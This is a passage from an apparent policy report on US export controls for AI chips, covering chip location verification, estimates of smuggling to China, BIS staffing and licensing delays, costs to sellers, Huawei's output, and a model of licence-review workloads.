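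The bill partly addresses this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes it as saying that nobody may interpret it as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Commerce therefore could not use the bill to impose the leases in 5G CATS, which stop a chip from computing. Timing a chip's replies gives the checker no control over the chip, but it does reveal roughly where a customer's machines are. Some governments will dislike that, though a customer who has accepted a licence for a named building has already disclosed the location.

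The claim that location verification is infeasible has become much harder to defend. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of reply timing on H100s, and NVIDIA has since built Fleet Intelligence, free software that data-centre operators install to monitor their accelerators and verify their identity and location. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for non-US "neoclouds", companies that rent out accelerators, so that customers could show BIS auditors where their accelerators were. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that it would continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

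This shows that large fleets can report their location. It is weaker evidence that the reports would be reliable if the owner were dishonest, because the operator installs the software and can remove it, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out. NVIDIA has not published a starting date, and Voltgrid News reports that the attestation behind the tool works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It would not cover the H100s in the Johor order. It also would not cover other companies' accelerators, which is a good reason for Commerce to set a standard that applies to all designers.

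Sellers seem willing to accept the tool if it helps them get licences. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the firm would adopt it if promising to do so won approval for its customers. He complained instead about the November rules, calling them "another hurdle" that he feared would slow sales to customers who had already passed background checks.

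BIS could offer that bargain now, without waiting for Congress, because sales to Malaysia need a licence. Buyers of newer chips would agree to monthly timed replies, and a chip that stopped replying would lead first to a video call and then to a visit, much as Avellar and Grunewald recommend. For the Johor site's H100s, BIS would have to either require something like the prototype or send an auditor, at a time the auditor chose, to switch on about 277 of the 2,000 chips.

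## Measuring the costs and results of licensing

An auditor who switches on 277 chips in Johor learns about only one building. Judging the whole licensing system requires knowing how many accelerators reach China despite the rules, how many arrive with permission, what the rules cost honest sellers, and whether Chinese companies build their own chips faster because of them. Nobody has good figures for all of this. For smuggling, the high end of the best estimate is more than five times the low end.

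### Estimates of smuggled chips

In October 2023, the researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist saw an even chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 accelerators into China in 2024. Their 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimates that about 140,000 were smuggled that year, though the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Grunewald and Fist extrapolated from sellers and deals that journalists had found. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock that sellers claimed implied about 100,000 H100s. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable, since dealers can advertise chips they have yet to find.

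The fullest update is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's, so one B200 counts as more than two.

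Epoch AI reached that figure in two ways. For exports, it added up the alleged diversions, discounted them for error, and scaled up the total to account for undetected schemes, which gave a median of 530,000. For sales in China, it multiplied the number of dealers by the chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000, which gave a median of 700,000.

| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Chips smuggled in 2025 | H100-equivalents to end of 2025 |
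|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates are close, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its model of Chinese dealers from the same paper.

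The alleged diversions total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two companies account for about nine-tenths of them. Epoch AI attributes 141,000 to the Supermicro scheme and 111,000 to Megaspeed, which has not been charged. Epoch AI acknowledges that possibly none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

The estimated number of smuggled chips depends most on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of it, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true allegations account for 150,000 H100-equivalents, smugglers moved 600,000 in total at a detection rate of 25 per cent, 1.5 million at 10 per cent, and fewer than 190,000 at 80 per cent.

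Trade statistics provide a check that relies less on journalists. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the price Earthmade paid, the $3.2 billion difference would be enough for about 11,000 servers, containing some 90,000 H100s. However, customs offices sometimes disagree on where goods come from, and some of those servers may not have contained controlled chips.

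Researchers who count only documented chips get far smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks through public records, found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and institutes had bought. It says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Other figures are probably too high. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wrote that more than a million deliberately downgraded NVIDIA chips had reached China through grey markets. That number probably includes lawful sales, because NVIDIA could legally sell the H20, one of the downgraded chips, in China until April 2025.

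### Seizures, prices and court cases

A rise in seizures may mean more smuggling or more searching. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made 232 seizures and 705 detentions of goods in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Those totals cover everything BIS controls, and that year's convictions included cases involving guns bound for Mexico and aircraft parts bound for Venezuela. BIS gives no separate figure for accelerators.

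Black-market prices should rise with the difficulty of smuggling, because dealers charge for risk. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, which suggests that the controls were a minor nuisance to buyers with money. Epoch AI mentions resale prices of one and a half to two times the manufacturer's. Even a reliable price would be hard to interpret, because it also depends on demand. When the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, demand for smuggled chips seems to have fallen, although enforcement had not improved.

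Prosecutions provide the most detail but are the last evidence to appear. BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer long before the charges became public. The number of cases also depends on how much effort prosecutors put in. BIS counted 162 indictments across all types of goods in 2025, up from 112 in 2024, and presents the increase as proof of tougher enforcement.

Random checks would give a better estimate than any of these. Tax authorities estimate evasion partly by auditing randomly chosen returns, since audits of suspicious returns reveal little about the others. BIS made 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, all but 54 of them after delivery, but its report does not give the results. The State Department does publish results for its checks on arms exports. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements* reports that fewer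 than a third of the cases closed that year were unfavourable. Officials chose which sales to check, so the rate for all arms exports is probably lower.

Suppose BIS reserved 300 of its post-delivery checks for accelerator shipments chosen at random, and 15 buyers failed. The failure rate in the sample would be 5 per cent, and the rate for all such shipments would very likely be between 3 and 8 per cent. The checks would still miss servers that a smuggler bought as a domestic customer.

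### Staff, queues and processing times

GAO, Congress's auditor, reports that BIS last carried out bureau-wide workforce planning in 2016 and that its funded posts rose from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024. Its headcount has since fallen by 101 people, or 19 per cent, according to federal personnel figures in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story carried by Transport Topics in spring 2026. At least 15 licensing officers had left by then, along with the director responsible for semiconductor licences.

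The administration wants to nearly double BIS's budget, from the $235 million Congress gave it for fiscal 2026 to $450 million for 2027, according to Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* reports that the request would pay for 1,077 posts. BIS's head told a House committee in July that enforcement was "spread too thin". Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked to increase enforcement posts from 299 to 669 and officials abroad from 25 to 65. The licensing unit would get 38 more posts, for engineers who would mainly support enforcement. More investigators would probably catch more smugglers, but they would do little to shorten the queue for licences.

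Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick argues that fines would cover the cost of new agents, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). In one recent case that supports this, Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million, more than the entire $179 million increase requested for enforcement. But fines like that come from large, solvent companies. A shell company with a rented address has nothing to collect, so an agency that judged its agents by revenue from fines would have a reason to leave small smugglers alone.

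BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, compared with nearly 38,000 applications and 38 days in fiscal 2023. Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), attributed the delays to lost staff and to Kessler's habit of reviewing applications personally. A person familiar with the agency told Bloomberg that closer control had not caused a backlog, and pointed to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 per cent fall in applications. BIS says 62 days is well within the legal limit of 90.

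The average processing time is weak evidence that BIS decides applications quickly, because it covers only the applications that BIS has finished. If officers clear ninety easy applications in 40 days each and leave ten difficult ones undecided for a year, the published average is still 40 days.

Exporters describe much longer waits. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed 31 firms in early 2026, and 56 per cent reported average reviews of more than 180 days. Firms that sold mainly to China reported a median of 210 days, and the rest reported 135. Several firms said that applications for China seemed to stall at the last stage, awaiting a decision from BIS's leaders. If they are right, hiring more licensing officers would not speed up those applications. CSIS recruited the firms through industry associations and warns that those with bad experiences were more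 likely to respond.

Better statistics would settle much of this argument. According to Congress Docket, a House bill, H.R. 8289, would make the Commerce Department report every quarter how many applications are on hold, with median times by country and product code. *Title 50* of the U.S. Code has required a yearly report to Congress on end-use checks and licence applications since August 2025. Britain publishes its licensing decisions each quarter, and the UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026) covers every quarter since 2008.

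The November 2026 rule adds applications to the queue. An existing data centre that applied on the first day and waited 180 days would receive a decision in mid-May, three months after its deadline for getting a licence.

### Approvals and deliveries

The number of licences can also be a poor guide to how much hardware moves. Records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November list 879,868 chips approved in 21 applications as of 11 May, or about 42,000 chips per application, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). A count of applications would give each of these the same weight as a request to export one machine tool. NVIDIA and AMD had sought permission for 3.4 million chips, and the approved buyers included Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and the carmaker BYD, according to Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*.

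In July the head of BIS told the committee that shipments of the approved chips had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The released records don't show how many chips arrived.

An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the 879,868 approved chips come to at least that many H100-equivalents, a third more than Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled through 2025. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January rule would allow up to one million, so the approvals are close to that maximum. Licensing on this scale could sharply increase China's computing power even if smuggling fell by half. BIS should therefore publish the number of chips requested, approved and delivered, and give each total in TPP.

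### Costs to sellers

Exporters complain most about delay. In the CSIS survey, 54 per cent said they had lost business or contracts because of it, and 76 per cent of those that gave a figure had more than $10 million of exports waiting. Some paid lawyers with personal connections at BIS to find out where an application stood. A small reseller could hardly afford that, and it would not have the full-time compliance staff employed by 94 per cent of the surveyed firms, nearly all of which have more than 500 workers.

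The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, got similar answers from 31 firms in July. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reports that 36 per cent had lost at least tens of millions of dollars and 73 per cent had lost sales to Chinese competitors. In 82 per cent of cases, the delayed goods had comparable foreign alternatives. These results are a good argument for quicker decisions on ordinary industrial goods. They are weaker evidence about accelerators, because the firms included energy and healthcare companies, and Chinese buyers would hardly have ordered millions of H200-class chips if they thought local ones were as good.

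The server assembler Gigabyte has paused some Southeast Asian orders while it waits for licences, 呂 reports. The region accounts for 20 to 25 per cent of its server business, and the company says demand has not fallen. If every order there waited 62 days, sales worth about 4 per cent of a year's server revenue would be delayed at any time. Gigabyte would have to finance that stock, but it would lose the sales only if customers gave up waiting.

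Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron are also assessing how the rules affect delivery. Taiwanese analysts expect a limited effect on the largest assemblers because American cloud companies buy most of their output, according to 聯合新聞網's *美國 BIS 祭出 AI 新規 法人評估對台半導體供應鏈影響有限*. The analysts expect some Southeast Asian projects to face longer delivery times and the cost of monthly reports, but think customers will mostly move data centres elsewhere and keep buying.

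### Huawei and China's total computing power

Critics of the controls say the largest cost comes later, because sales in a protected home market pay for better Huawei chips. Their evidence includes the 572,000 accelerators Huawei reportedly shipped in the first half of 2026.

Huawei's output is hard to establish. The Townhall article gives no source for that figure, or for the more than 300,000 it reports for a year earlier. In June 2025 the US government estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, according to a July letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). By December, officials who favoured H200 sales were citing a forecast of "a few million" Ascend 910C chips for 2026, according to another letter from the committee (2025). The estimates may differ partly because they count different products. High forecasts were also politically useful because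 they made selling H200s look harmless.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 also impressed the officials who favoured H200 sales. They found that it performed as well as an NVIDIA system of 72 Blackwell chips, though it needs 384 Ascend chips to do so, more than five for each Blackwell chip.

Supporters of the controls reply that China still has far less computing power than it wants. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is about a third of China's total computing power and 3 per cent of the world's, which implies that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 9 per cent of the world total. Within five months, NVIDIA and AMD asked to send it 3.4 million more. Companies may have padded their orders, and Beijing might have blocked some of them, but the requests would not have been that large if Huawei could meet China's demand. Of 22 notable models that Chinese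 developers had built by 2025 without foreign partners, Grunewald and Fist counted only two trained on Chinese chips.

The two sides are partly talking about different years, since controls can keep China short of computing power now and still leave it with a stronger chip industry in 2032. The H20 offers some evidence of how much of Huawei's growth would have happened without the controls. After Washington allowed sales of the chip again in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of it, protecting its own industry for reasons that American licensing does not control. This weakens the case that open sales would have held Huawei back, though Chinese companies might well have bought H20s if Beijing had left the choice to them.

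### Reviewing every shipment or certifying firms

A licensing system must also be manageable for its staff. The numbers below are invented because nobody has measured them for AI servers. Suppose exporters send 20,000 shipments a year to places for which they need a licence, and 200 of the orders are dishonest.

In one system, officials review every shipment. The 20,000 reviews a year take 6 hours each, or 120,000 hours in all. An officer works 1,600 hours a year, so the agency needs 75 officers. With 50, it would fall behind by about 6,700 applications a year. The reviews stop only 60 of the 200 bad orders, or 30 per cent, because dishonest buyers send good paperwork.

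In the other system, officials certify 40 firms, spend 600 hours a year inspecting each, and pick 5 per cent of the firms' sales at random for a thorough 20-hour check before shipping. This takes 44,000 hours a year, or about 28 officers. The check catches 80 per cent of the bad orders it examines, but it examines few bad orders. Stopping the rest depends on the firms, so the table varies the share of dishonest orders that certified firms refuse and uncertified firms would have accepted.

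| System | Officers | Bad orders stopped, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Review every shipment | 75 | 60 |
| 40 certified firms that refuse 10 per cent | 28 | 27 |
| 40 certified firms that refuse 50 per cent | 28 | 104 |
| 200 certified firms that refuse 50 per cent | 88 | 104 |
| 40 certified firms that refuse 10 per cent, with better-aimed checks | 28 | 56 |

Which system is cheaper depends on the number of firms and the time each review takes. Certification stops being cheaper at about 167 firms, a number that a scheme covering every sizeable reseller could easily reach. If officials could review a shipment in 2 hours, reviewing every shipment would take only 25 officers.

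With random checks on 5 per cent of sales, certification stops more diversion than full review only if firms refuse more than about 27 per cent of bad orders. The checks add little, since they would catch only 8 of 200 bad orders even if firms refused none. In the last row, officials use warning signs, such as a new company or an unusual payer, to choose which sales to check, and the same 1,000 checks cover a quarter of the bad orders that firms did not refuse. The threshold then falls to 12.5 per cent.

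A mixed system looks best on these numbers. If 400 of the shipments were very large, officials could give each of them the 20-hour check by adding 5 officers. That would cover deals like the 21 applications for China, where one mistake could release 42,000 chips. The mixed system would need 33 officers in total, less than half as many as full review.

BIS could measure the refusal rate by sending the same suspicious test orders to certified and uncertified firms and comparing how many each group turns down.
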